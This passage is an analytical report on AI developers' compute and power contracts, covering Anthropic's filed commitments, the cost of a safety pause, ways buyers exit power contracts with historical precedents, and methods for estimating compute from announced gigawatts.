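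The evidence for the purchase is good but incomplete. OnePWR's financial adviser, Piper Sandler, announced a $3.4 billion sale to a "frontier AI lab" without naming the buyer or the capacity. Anthropic's filing describes planned gas-powered sites, but EconoTimes notes that the filing does not connect them to OnePWR. The buyer's identity and the 1.7 GW figure therefore depend on the Financial Times's reporting.

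The reported price is $2 million per MW, close to the estimated cost per MW of Entergy's seven proposed gas plants for Meta. Buying generators puts a different kind of pressure on Anthropic than signing a 20-year power contract would. An owner pays up front and can later sell or move the generators, while a company that wants to leave a contract must find someone to take over the payments. Owned generators also appear on the balance sheet. The $3.4 billion price is seven times what Anthropic spent on all property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

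The $900.9 billion total does not show how much Anthropic will pay for energy, and much of its electricity is included in its cloud payments. Forkast reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $10 billion over six years for 133 MW of capacity in Norway, which is $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt. At $80 per MWh, power would cost about $0.7 billion of that, a little under 6 percent. If the same share applied to all of Anthropic's commitments, energy would account for roughly $50 billion. The true share could differ, because some contracts cover buildings without chips and others probably leave out fuel.

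### Whether Anthropic can afford the payments

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of $67.8 billion. That is slightly less than the $70.7 billion it has committed to pay in the 12 months from September 30. If its revenue stopped growing, it would not cover these commitments, and Anthropic would also have to pay its staff and other costs.

The filing says Anthropic must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. It also says, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". Both statements can be true because the current growth rate is so high. Revenue was 47 percent higher than in the previous quarter and 12 times higher than a year earlier.

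*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projects Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters under two growth assumptions. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate, it would total $193.6 billion, and the year's commitments would take up little more than a third of it. If growth slows, revenue would total $81.7 billion, leaving $11 billion after those commitments. Other costs, excluding a non-cash charge for matching donations, ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, so Anthropic would fall roughly $12 billion short in the slower case.

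Anthropic could easily cover the first year's commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion before the share sale. The sale raised around $81 billion, according to *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026), which calls it the biggest ever. Nearly all of that money should have gone to the company, since existing shareholders were offering only about 3 percent of the shares (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic therefore had roughly $210 billion, about three times the first year's commitments.

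After September 2027, payments average $117 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by almost three-quarters from its third-quarter level to match them. Few of Anthropic's customers have committed to stay that long. Kahn reports that at the end of June they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. Anthropic is trying to move these customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would pass on to them some of its own obligations to suppliers.

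Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company allows for this risk by planning around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. This protects Anthropic only if its forecasts are sound and it keeps planning this way. Its commitments grew several times over in the next six months, and EconoTimes does not report which forecast the $900.9 billion is based on.

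### The part that Anthropic might not have to pay

According to the first amendment, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 percent, is conditional or terminable. A party can end some of these contracts, and others take effect only if a supplier obtains financing, a building or regulatory approval. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure its lease on a facility. Nscale, another supplier, has promised only its best efforts to raise the money it needs.

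Conditions like these do little to help a developer that wants to slow down, because they depend on Lambda's landlord or Nscale's lenders rather than on Anthropic. They are more likely to leave Anthropic short of compute when credit is scarce. The amendment does not give a separate figure for the contracts that Anthropic itself could choose to end.

This flexibility is even more limited in the first year. The first amendment's figures put the total due by September 2027 at $69.8 billion, and only $4.3 billion of the conditional or terminable amount falls due by then. About 94 percent of the first year's payments are therefore outside this group.

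The SpaceX contract is the most flexible large commitment with public terms, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the original agreement set lower fees for May and June 2026, while capacity was increasing. The companies later expanded the arrangement, and Forlini reports that the deals could now be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

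Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's payments under the two current SpaceX agreements at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity. The parties can give notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March 2027, so Anthropic could leave both by the end of May 2027, which would save it about $37 billion a year. No power contract with public terms lets a buyer end such large payments at so little cost.

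The $900.9 billion seems to include SpaceX payments only up to the earliest date Anthropic could leave the deals. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that longer-term firm contracts account for $45.8 billion of the payments due in the year to September 2027. After the $4.3 billion of conditional payments, less than $20 billion remains for SpaceX, much less than a full year of the capacity would cost. If Anthropic kept the capacity, its payments that year would therefore exceed the $70.7 billion in the filing.

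In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which according to its filing cost "significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. Compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributes mainly to the short-term compute and to $2 billion of charges for matching donations.

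Anthropic plans to replace some of this short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity through Anthropic Direct, but this will make its commitments harder to exit.

The program still lets Anthropic put off most of a new site's cost by securing the building and power first and committing to chips later. But Anthropic can no longer do this at every site, because it has already agreed to $125.2 billion in rent on five-year leases under the program, Forlini reports.

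### What would happen in a safety pause

In June 2026, in a statement quoted by R&D World, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, however, Anthropic will not pace frontier development alone, and most measures to pace it must apply across the industry.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the first amendment to the prospectus, it added that it might "imminently" meet a threshold in its safety policy for progress that AI itself has dramatically accelerated. By November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Additional safety requirements could therefore delay a model while Anthropic is still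 paying for the compute it reserved to train and run it.

It is unclear whether the compute and power contracts allow for a pause. The conditions described in the first amendment concern termination rights, financing, facilities and regulatory approvals. A voluntary decision by Anthropic to stop training doesn't fit any of the conditions on suppliers, so Anthropic would presumably have to keep paying under any contract it had no right to terminate. A government-ordered pause might be different, depending on each contract's terms on changes in the law.

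Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives them some room to choose a pause and could help them defend a costly safety decision to shareholders, but it doesn't release the company from contracts with its suppliers.

Anthropic could probably afford a short pause anyway. Even with no revenue, its roughly $210 billion would cover the committed payments and its other costs for almost two years. A pause in training would be much less severe than losing all revenue, because customers could keep using existing models. The larger danger is that customers would leave for a rival that had not paused, just as payments were approaching $117 billion a year. The commitments therefore make a long pause by one company much harder than a pause of a few months, and give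 Anthropic a financial reason to want its rivals to pause at the same time.

### What other companies disclose

SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic, and its filings gave a monthly price, an end date and a notice period for one agreement, which is more than Anthropic discloses about most of its contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's third-quarter accounts show that an unnamed "Customer B" paid it $5.03 billion, or 34.5 percent of its revenue. Bloomberg has identified the customer as Anthropic. The amount matches the $5 billion of short-term compute in Anthropic's accounts, although neither company confirms the link.

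SpaceX also removed the construction cost of two computing clusters from its prospectus. An earlier draft gave the cost as $2.7 million per MW, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That is about a quarter of the usual cost in the industry. The final version still shows what Anthropic pays, but without the construction cost it is harder to judge how much of that price is profit, and so how much room SpaceX has to renegotiate.

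Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon are public companies, so they report their purchase commitments and leases that have not yet started. They generally report totals that combine AI data centers with everything else they buy, and they don't have to list every power contract. Those totals may not include a nuclear power purchase agreement if the buyer pays only for what the plant produces and has not committed to a minimum. Sellers often disclose more. For example, Vistra and Constellation have announced the plants, capacity and length of their contracts with Meta, but not the prices.

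Google, Amazon and Microsoft also include Anthropic's commitments to them in their backlogs, which report future revenue from signed contracts. Adding Anthropic's commitments to those backlogs would therefore count the same money twice. Sean calls Anthropic's $276.2 billion in commitments a firm floor under the backlogs, but that holds only if Anthropic can pay.

The balance sheet could be most misleading for Meta's lease on the Hyperion campus. A tenant includes optional extensions in its lease liability only if it is reasonably certain to use them. If Meta is not reasonably certain, its accounts would show about four years of rent for a campus it might occupy for decades. Its promise to compensate investors if it leaves within 16 years adds to the liability only the amount Meta thinks it will probably have to pay. Meta announced both terms publicly, but an investor who looked only at the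 balance sheet would underestimate how hard it would be to leave.

The largest gap in the filings is OpenAI's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares and was considering a listing in 2027. It will have to publish its prospectus before it markets the shares. Until then, most public information about its commitments comes from its own announcements, press reports and its suppliers. Little is publicly known, for example, about when OpenAI could cancel its reported $300 billion contract with Oracle or what it would owe for unused capacity. It is also not known whether OpenAI has guaranteed any power contracts, as Anthropic has. OpenAI could be less tied to its sites than its announcements suggest, or it could owe more than outsiders have been able to calculate.

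## How buyers leave, resell or renegotiate

A company that no longer wants the power it has agreed to buy can resell the power, transfer the contract, pay to end it, renegotiate or default. All five options cost less when another buyer wants the power.

### Five ways out

Resale is the simplest exit because the buyer usually doesn't need the seller's permission. Under a physical PPA, the buyer can sell the electricity on the wholesale market, though in the US this requires federal authorization. The buyer still bears the risk of low market prices until the contract ends. Under a virtual PPA, the buyer receives no electricity to resell.

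Assignment passes the contract to another buyer. The seller normally has to agree, because it borrowed against the original buyer's credit. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of US investor-owned utilities, publishes a standard wholesale power contract that lets either side refuse an assignment for any reason, with exceptions such as a transfer to an affiliate with equally good credit. Even after a transfer, the original buyer may have to pay if the new one does not, unless the seller has released the original buyer from the contract.

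A termination fee turns the future loss into a single payment. In wholesale contracts, the fee is often the discounted difference between the contract price and the market price over the remaining years. At a 6 percent discount rate, the buyer in the earlier example, which lost $263 million a year by reselling 1 GW, would owe about $2.6 billion to leave 15 years early. That is no cheaper than reselling, but it ends the buyer's exposure to further falls in the market price. Utility exit fees such as AEP Ohio's are a fixed number of months of minimum charges, so they stay the same even when other customers are waiting for the capacity.

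Renegotiation can produce a lower price, a smaller quantity or a later start. A seller has reason to agree if it has another customer waiting, or if it fears that the buyer will go bankrupt and pay even less.

In a default, the buyer stops paying. The seller can take any collateral, call on any guarantor and sue for the rest. A US company in bankruptcy can also reject the contract, which leaves the seller with a claim for damages alongside the other creditors. Default or bankruptcy makes sense only for a company that has little left to lose. A subsidiary with few assets could default more cheaply than its parent, which is why sellers ask for guarantees.

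The table gives the usual position for each type of contract, though individual terms differ.

| Contract | Resale | Transfer to another user | Leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical PPA | On the wholesale market | With the seller's consent | Pay for the seller's loss |
| Virtual PPA | Clean energy credits only | With the seller's consent | Pay for the seller's loss |
| Utility service | Usually none | Limited by the tariff or contract | Exit fee or remaining minimum bills |
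| On-site plant | Only if the site can export power | To another user of the site | Pay off the plant, or return rented turbines |
| Right to buy future power | Nothing to resell | Depends on the agreement | Let the right lapse |

### The Washington nuclear default

In August 1983 the Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utilities in Washington State, announced a default on its bonds for two nuclear plants, projects 4 and 5. It had borrowed $2.25 billion to build the plants and never finished them. The magazine Financial History (2022) describes this as the largest municipal bond default in US history up to that time.

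Utilities in the Pacific Northwest expected electricity use to keep growing by 7 percent a year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983), and by 1974 the agency had set out to build five reactors to meet that demand. In 1976 the head of the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that sells power from the region's dams, pressed utilities that had not yet joined the last two projects to do so. He warned that BPA might be unable to meet their needs by mid-1983 if they stayed out, *Financial History* reports.

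The 88 utilities that joined signed unusually strict take-or-pay contracts. Each promised to pay its share of the annual cost, including debt payments, whether or not the plants ever operated, and these promises were the bondholders' only security.

The forecast proved wrong, partly because the reactors themselves made electricity more expensive. Delays helped raise the estimated cost of all five from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982. BPA spread the cost of the first three across its customers, and its wholesale price rose fourfold between 1979 and 1983. Higher prices slowed demand growth to 4 percent a year, and forecasters then expected only 2 percent. Demand doubles in about 10 years at 7 percent annual growth, but takes 35 at 2 percent. The agency canceled projects 4 and 5 in January 1982, leaving the utilities to pay $7 billion in principal and interest over 30 years.

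Many of them refused and went to court. One small cooperative, OPALCO, put its share at $45 million, enough to raise its members' rates by 60 percent. It filed for bankruptcy protection at the end of 1982.

In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that public utilities in the state had lacked the legal authority to sign their contracts. As Financial History summarizes the decision, the contracts committed the utilities to pay for a plant's capability instead of electricity, and to guarantee the debt of a plant they did not own. The 28 public bodies in the case held 70 percent of the obligations, according to Casemine's *Ultra Vires Contracts and the Limitations of Municipal Authority*. The other 60 utilities escaped their obligations too. Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

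The contracts for the first three reactors had similar payment terms, but they held. BPA backed them, and the Washington Public Power Supply System's *1985 Annual Report* records that in January 1986 the US Supreme Court left in place a ruling that they were valid. The strength of a take-or-pay promise therefore depended on who made it and who backed it, as well as on its terms.

AI companies can't count on escaping their contracts the same way. The ruling rested on the limited powers state law gave public bodies, whereas a private company can sign almost any lawful contract its board approves. Most AI buyers have also promised less, since an ordinary PPA would not make them pay for an unfinished reactor. Expensive electricity would also do less to reduce demand for AI, because electricity is a small share of the cost of compute. The closer parallel is with the behavior of the Northwest's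 utilities, which signed early because they feared a shortage and discovered that they had overestimated demand only after they had promised to pay.

### The gas pipelines' take-or-pay crisis

US gas pipelines got into financial trouble in the 1980s because they owed long-term payments to suppliers while their customers became free to leave. Many cloud companies and data center landlords could end up in the same position, including Oracle in Michigan.

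Interstate pipelines bought gas from producers and resold it to local distributors. Their take-or-pay contracts required them to pay for 70 to 95 percent of the gas that the wells could deliver, whether or not they took it, as Manning, Carretta and White explain in *Gas Inventory Charges* (1990). The pipelines passed some of this risk on through minimum bills, which required distributors to pay for two-thirds to 90 percent of their contracted gas. A federal appeals court said that under take-or-pay contracts, the seller bears the risks of production and "the buyer bears the risk of market demand."

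Many pipelines signed contracts between 1977 and 1982, when gas was expensive, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Petitioner v. Associated Gas Distributors, et al* (1989). Manning and colleagues add that pipelines accepted high prices to avoid more shortages like those of the 1970s. Supply then grew while a recession, warm winters and cheap oil reduced demand.

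The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made things harder for the pipelines. In 1984 it removed the cost of gas from minimum bills, which it considered anticompetitive. In 1985 it pushed pipelines to carry gas that customers had bought directly from producers. Customers could now leave for cheaper gas, but the pipelines were still bound by their own contracts. The pipelines' securities filings showed potential liabilities of $2.88 billion at the end of 1984 and $7.85 billion by September 1986.

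FERC found that gas pipeline companies ran up at least $24 billion of take-or-pay exposure from 1983 through 1987 but made only about $700 million in take-or-pay payments. They settled much of the rest. By the end of 1989, they had paid producers $8.6 billion to remove $16 billion of existing liabilities and $28 billion of future ones, or less than 20 cents on the dollar.

Producers probably accepted so little because they still had the gas. A pipeline company owed the full price of gas it had not taken, but the producer could sell that gas to someone else, so it lost money only from the fall in price and the delay.

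FERC then had to divide the cost of the settlements. Under a policy it called "equitable sharing," a pipeline that absorbed 25 to 50 percent of its settlement costs could bill its customers directly for an equal amount. It could try to recover the rest through a surcharge on all the gas it sold or carried. The Justice Department reports that pipelines absorbed about $3.4 billion of the $8.6 billion. Customers paid another $3.4 billion in direct charges, and surcharges covered the remaining $1.8 billion.

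The direct charges caused the most trouble. FERC based each customer's share on how much it had cut its purchases, so customers that had switched to cheaper gas paid the most. A federal appeals court rejected this method in December 1989 because it imposed new charges for purchasing decisions made years earlier. FERC's next restructuring was more favorable to the pipelines. GAO (1993), the auditor for Congress, reported that the restructuring let pipelines recover from customers the prudent costs of ending or changing gas contracts.

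If many compute customers left, cloud companies would have similar reasons to buy out their power contracts, and generators with another buyer would have similar reasons to accept.

The comparison with gas pipelines fails in two ways. No regulator sets the price of compute, so a cloud company could not ask one to spread its losses across every customer's bill. Pipelines also typically had five years to take gas they had already paid for, but a data center can't later take electricity it paid for and didn't use. But state regulators set electricity prices, so they could face the same problem as FERC if a data center stopped paying for plants that a utility had built to serve it.

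### Microsoft's canceled leases

Technology companies have already abandoned large data center plans, though often before firmly committing to them. In February 2025 the brokerage TD Cowen said that Microsoft had canceled US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts," let more than 1 GW of agreements on larger sites expire, and walked away from several deals of about 100 MW each (Vlastelica and Purnell, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*, 2025). A month later TD Cowen said that Microsoft had abandoned 2 GW of projects in the US and Europe over six months (Babu and Lamba, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, 2025).

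The voided leases made up less than 2 percent of the roughly 20 GW Microsoft was leasing, according to Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* An analyst quoted by Data Center Dynamics (2025) said that many of the leases Microsoft moves in and out of "were never officially signed." Microsoft had made firmer commitments elsewhere, including binding preliminary agreements for more than 5 GW, according to The Decoder.

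Microsoft's behavior at its own sites is better evidence about power contracts. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Microsoft had frozen construction at several campuses of hundreds of megawatts each, even though the campuses had secured power and all the necessary approvals. This is evidence against the claim that power contracts force a company to grow, though it would be stronger if the public knew how much Microsoft had to pay for the power it left unused.

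TD Cowen first suspected that Microsoft was pulling back because it had more capacity than it needed, then attributed the retreat to OpenAI's shift toward other suppliers. Google took over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up abroad, and Meta took over some in the US. Microsoft's retreat may therefore have changed who would own the computers more than how many the industry would install.

It did not last long either. By November 2025 Microsoft had committed more than $60 billion to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). Its capital spending in the quarter to September 2026 was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026). The shortfall could reflect late deliveries as easily as caution.

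### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI has revised its compute plans both down and up. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending by 2030, down from an earlier figure of $1.4 trillion, Futurism reported. Altman had spread the $1.4 trillion over about eight years, so part of the cut came from the earlier end date. Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the projection had risen to $750 billion by July. A presentation prepared that month put it at $856 billion, but Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure.

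The revised projections suggest that much of the $1.4 trillion that reports called a commitment was never a firm obligation. The revisions do not, however, release OpenAI from any contract it has signed.

OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, after talks with Oracle dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). OpenAI said it would put the capacity in other locations. Three weeks after the news, the developer Crusoe announced that it would build two data centers there for Microsoft, with a 900 MW on-site power plant, as O'Brien reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (2026). When compute is scarce, an AI company can leave a site and the landlord can still find another tenant.

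OpenAI's finances have since become tighter. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

Raising money has become harder too. OpenAI cut the target for a funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Before the sell-off, Nvidia had already reduced a proposed guarantee for OpenAI's planned Ohio site from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia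 scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*).

A shortage of money would test long-term contracts more severely than Microsoft's retreat did. When Microsoft retreated, Google and Meta were looking for capacity, but a developer that ran out of money in a downturn might find no one to take its place.

### Projects canceled in 2026

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that cancellations doubled in 2026 and that developers halted about $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter. By October, at least 47 large US projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused, according to a Financial Times report cited in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk after the November elections. Many of those plans might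 never have gone ahead anyway.

Few of these cases show how binding a power contract is, because projects often stop for lack of permits, money or a customer. Crusoe paused a Wyoming data center after it failed to win customers including Google (Collins, 2026, *Crusoe said it had "paused" a plan*). Other buyers may be able to leave when a supplier fails to deliver, as Anthropic could if Nscale missed its deadlines in West Virginia.

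No technology company is widely reported to have cancelled a long-term contract with an operating power plant. The contracts may be too expensive to break, or power may have been scarce enough that companies wanted to keep it.

### What a pause would do

A developer that paused voluntarily would almost certainly still owe its power payments. Force majeure clauses excuse a party when an event outside its control prevents it from doing what it promised. Under the Edison Electric Institute's standard contract, a buyer can't claim force majeure because it has lost its markets or can't use or resell the power economically. Pausing training is within the developer's control, and it would not prevent the developer from taking or paying for electricity.

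A government order would strengthen the developer's claim of force majeure, but perhaps not by enough. If the order banned only training, the site could still use power for other work, so the developer could still meet its obligations. An order to close the data center would be a better basis for the claim. Even then, many contracts do not excuse payments that are already due, and the wording of a take-or-pay clause would determine whether the minimum fell during the closure. A virtual PPA would probably continue unchanged, because the developer never takes delivery of the power.

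Change-in-law clauses might not help either. In power contracts, they usually cover new taxes or environmental rules that raise the cost of supply, and either assign that cost to one side or require renegotiation. A developer would need a clause that also covered restrictions on its own business. Gas pipelines faced a similar problem when FERC freed their customers from minimum bills but left the pipelines bound by their contracts with producers.

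Courts can excuse a party when a new law destroys the main purpose of a contract, but they apply this doctrine narrowly. A buyer whose data center could still serve customers would have difficulty qualifying.

The government would not necessarily compensate anyone. In Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923), a company lost a profitable contract to buy steel because the government requisitioned the mill's output during the First World War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the company nothing for the lost contract. Congress could still include compensation for companies in a law ordering a pause, which would shift some of the loss to taxpayers.

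The size of the loss would depend on whether the pause covered only training or also serving customers. Most computers that train models can also run them. In Amodei's simplified example, half of a developer's compute goes to training, so a developer that paused training could double the compute available to customers. It might not find enough customers at current prices, but it could cut prices or rent out the surplus.

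If every developer paused training at once, the industry's supply of compute for customers could double, and the price of compute would probably fall sharply. Most sites would still earn enough to keep running, so utilities would still receive their payments. Developers and chip owners would bear most of the loss from lower prices, while customers would get cheaper AI.

A long pause in training would be harder to handle at sites still under construction. These sites have no chips to switch to other work, and the pause could remove the reason to buy any. Their developers might have to pay minimum charges for power they had never used, or reimburse a utility for a grid connection they no longer wanted.

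If developers stopped serving customers, the damage would be far greater. They would lose the revenue that pays for their compute, and many companies would try to resell power at the same time. A developer that ran out of money would leave its cloud supplier with the power bill. If the supplier also failed, the loss would pass to generators, lenders and utilities, and regulators might allow the utilities to recover part of it from other electricity customers.

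## Estimating future compute from power contracts

The power a site can draw limits how many accelerators it can run, so the size of a power contract roughly indicates how much compute the site could support. An estimate for a single site can easily be off by a factor of two or three. Estimates for a whole company are less reliable, because different announcements count some of the same gigawatts and some of the planned data centers are never built.

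### From a gigawatt to operations per year

Part of a site's power goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The rest, called IT power, runs the computing equipment. Engineers call the ratio of total power to IT power the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Dividing the IT power by what each accelerator needs, including its share of the servers and network, gives the number of accelerators. The full formula is

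operations per year = site power ÷ PUE ÷ power per accelerator × operations per second × utilization × seconds per year

Utilization here means the share of the chips' theoretical maximum that they achieve over the year, counting idle time.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how it estimates the capacity of AI data centers, assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most other operators. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of its accelerators alone, and that other IT equipment adds 14 percent. The accelerator in those servers, the B200, draws up to 1.2 kW. It performs up to 5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 8-bit format that developers commonly use for training. With an assumed utilization of 30 percent, the calculation for a 1 GW site is:

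1,000 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 714 MW of IT power

1.2 kW × 1.53 × 1.14 ≈ 2.09 kW per accelerator

714,000 kW ÷ 2.09 kW ≈ 341,000 accelerators

341,000 × 5 × 10^15 ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 operations per second

1.7 × 10^21 × 0.3 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^28 operations per year

Researchers often give a site's capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match its peak speed. This site would have about 860,000. The same inputs give 995,000 for the 824 MW of IT power at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1,019,000. Epoch AI uses much the same method, so the agreement is stronger evidence for the arithmetic than for the assumptions.

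Chip data is easy to misread. Nvidia usually advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure but that most work can't use. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200s, so confusing a GB200 with a B200 changes the result by another factor of two.

### How far the estimate can be off

The table changes one input at a time and then all three together.

| Input | Value used above | Alternatives | Operations per year |
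|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.4 | 1.5 to 1.2 | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^28 |
| H100 equivalents per MW of IT power | 1,210 | 790 to 2,290 | 1.1 to 3.1 × 10^28 |
| Utilization | 30% | 20% to 40% | 1.1 to 2.2 × 10^28 |
| All three | | | 0.7 to 4.8 × 10^28 |

The type of chip makes the biggest difference. The low value comes from New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips. That site has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less compute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects the high value for a Google site in Nebraska in 2028, after newer chips arrive. An estimate based on a contract signed in 2026 for a site that opens in 2029 therefore lacks its most important input, the type of chip.

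The overhead for servers and networks matters much less. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses a multiplier of 1.82, based on older servers. Replacing the 1.74 in the calculation above with 1.82 lowers the result by 4 percent.

Utilization is the hardest input to observe. Epoch AI finds that data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, less than the steady load KPMG assumes. But power draw alone isn't enough to calculate utilization, because a chip waiting for data can draw a lot of power while doing little computation.

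A utility service contract sets the most power a site may draw, while a nuclear power purchase agreement delivers a fairly constant amount of energy. Estimating a site's capacity from a power purchase agreement therefore also requires knowing how much of that capacity the site uses on average. If it uses 70 percent, 1 GW supplied around the clock would cover the yearly use of a 1.43 GW site.

### Anthropic's announced gigawatts

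The Information's September 2026 tally of Anthropic's compute deals came to at least 14.8 GW. If all the chips are B200s, that implies 12.8 million H100 equivalents if the figure is total site power, or 17.9 million if it is IT power. Announcements often leave this unclear. For example, *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a new campus in Louisiana will draw 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of usable compute, and either number could appear in a headline.

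Much of the 14.8 GW does not yet have a known location. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that only about 5.9 to 9.6 GW is contracted to specific sites, and it forecasts that this capacity will be online in 2028. That would be enough to power B200 chips equivalent to 5 to 8 million H100s.

The table lists several of Anthropic's deals and what each gigawatt figure measures. The Amazon and Google figures come from inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, the West Virginia figure from The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*, and the Texas figure from Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*.

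| Supplier | Announced capacity | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Cloud compute on Amazon's chips |
| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW | Chips for delivery from 2027 to 2031 |
| AMD | Up to 2 GW | Chips, subject to conditions |
| Fluidstack, five sites | 1.43 GW | IT power in buildings |
| Nscale, West Virginia | 460 MW | Rented compute |
| Hut 8, Texas | About 350 MW | Compute at a site under development |

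A deal for "up to" a given capacity can commit the buyer to paying for far less. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years in return for up to 5 GW. Spread evenly, that is about $10 billion a year, which would pay for only 0.6 to 0.8 GW at the rates in Anthropic's recent rental deals, $12.5 billion to $16 billion a year per gigawatt. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper, but even if Amazon made no profit and charged only Epoch AI's estimated cost of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the money would cover only about 1.2 GW.

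Estimates for a single supplier can also vary widely, depending on whether yearly figures are cumulative. Peterson reports that Broadcom indicated demand from Anthropic of 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. If the 10 GW doesn't include the 5 GW, Broadcom's chips alone would total 15 GW, slightly more than The Information's count for all suppliers.

### A growth path from the delivery dates

Parekh cites a projection by Measured AI, a newsletter on AI construction, that estimates capacity by year from Anthropic's deals. The table converts that capacity into compute, assuming that the gigawatts are total site power, that capacity added in 2026 uses B200s, and that chips improve by 40 percent a year.

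| Year | Capacity | H100 equivalents | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 GW | 0.9 million | |
| 2026 | 5 GW | 4.0 million | 4.6 times |
| 2027 | 9.5 GW | 9.4 million | 2.4 times |
| 2028 | 15 GW | 18.7 million | 2.0 times |

The starting point can be checked against Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. At recent rental prices, that pays for 2.5 to 3.2 GW, which is consistent with the company growing from 1.4 GW to 5 GW during the year. Peterson estimates a slightly higher starting point of 2 GW at the beginning of 2026 and expects over 30 GW by the end of the decade.

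The projected growth is fast in 2026 and then falls below recent trends. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3x per year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Anthropic's compute spending has grown faster, by 4x per year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Like the drop in its payments after 2030, this doesn't show that Anthropic plans to slow down. It buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so by December 2026 it would have signed most of its contracts for 2027 but only some of those for 2028.

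### Comparison with independent forecasts

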